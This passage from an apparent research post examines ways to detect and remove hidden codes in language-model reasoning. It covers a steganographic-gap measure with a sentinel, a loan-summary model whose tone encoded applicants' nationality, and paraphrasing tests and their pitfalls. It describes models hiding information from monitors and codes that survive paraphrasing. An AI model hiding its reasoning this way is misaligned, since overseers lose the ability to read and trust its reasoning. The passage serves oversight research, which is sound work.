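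A gap of zero also doesn't guarantee that a human reader would notice what the text conveys. In another experiment, a model learned to summarize loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision in the training data. The sentinel used the tone to predict the decision as accurately as the receiver did, so by this measure the summaries contained no hidden message.

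All these experiments used codes that the researchers deliberately created or encouraged. The results show that the measure responds to a known code, but not yet how well it would find one that a model developed unprompted.

### Paraphrasing in training and in use

*Sabotage Risk Report* describes the test on Opus 4.6 as showing that the model does equally well on mathematics when a paraphrase replaces its reasoning. But the test trained new copies of the model on paraphrased examples and then let them write freely, so it did not replace any reasoning while the model was working.

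A more direct test would pause the model after each paragraph, reword what it had written, and let it continue from the new version. This would remove a fragile code before the model could use it, and no other model would have to learn the code first. But the model would be reading text unlike what it normally writes, which could distract it. In an exploratory trial, Roger found that asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, several times the effect of training on paraphrases.

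A tester therefore has to measure the effect of the blocks separately. If accuracy fell from 90% to 83% with blocks alone and to 81% with blocks and paraphrasing, only the last 2 points could come from the rewording, and even those might be due to the unfamiliar style. The tester could also train the model on its own unparaphrased reasoning in blocks, to get it used to the format without exposing it to paraphrased text.

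Training the model while a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning would make the rewritten text familiar too, but it would also favor codes that this paraphraser misses. A high score after such training might mean that the model reasons in plain language or that it has found a code that survives paraphrasing. If the paraphraser is used only after training, the model has already settled on any code it uses, like a player in matching pennies who has set the coin. A tester who trains with one paraphraser can keep some of this advantage by using a different one for the final check, although a code that survives one may survive others.

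The paraphraser can adapt as well. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for a small steganographic gap and penalizing it whenever the receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning understandable to the sentinel, while the receiver kept the benefit. A paraphraser trained without the reward for a small gap did not achieve this. The reasoning model stayed fixed, so it could not respond with a new code. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models generally have much more trouble learning to reason in hidden form than learning to hide a message they are given.
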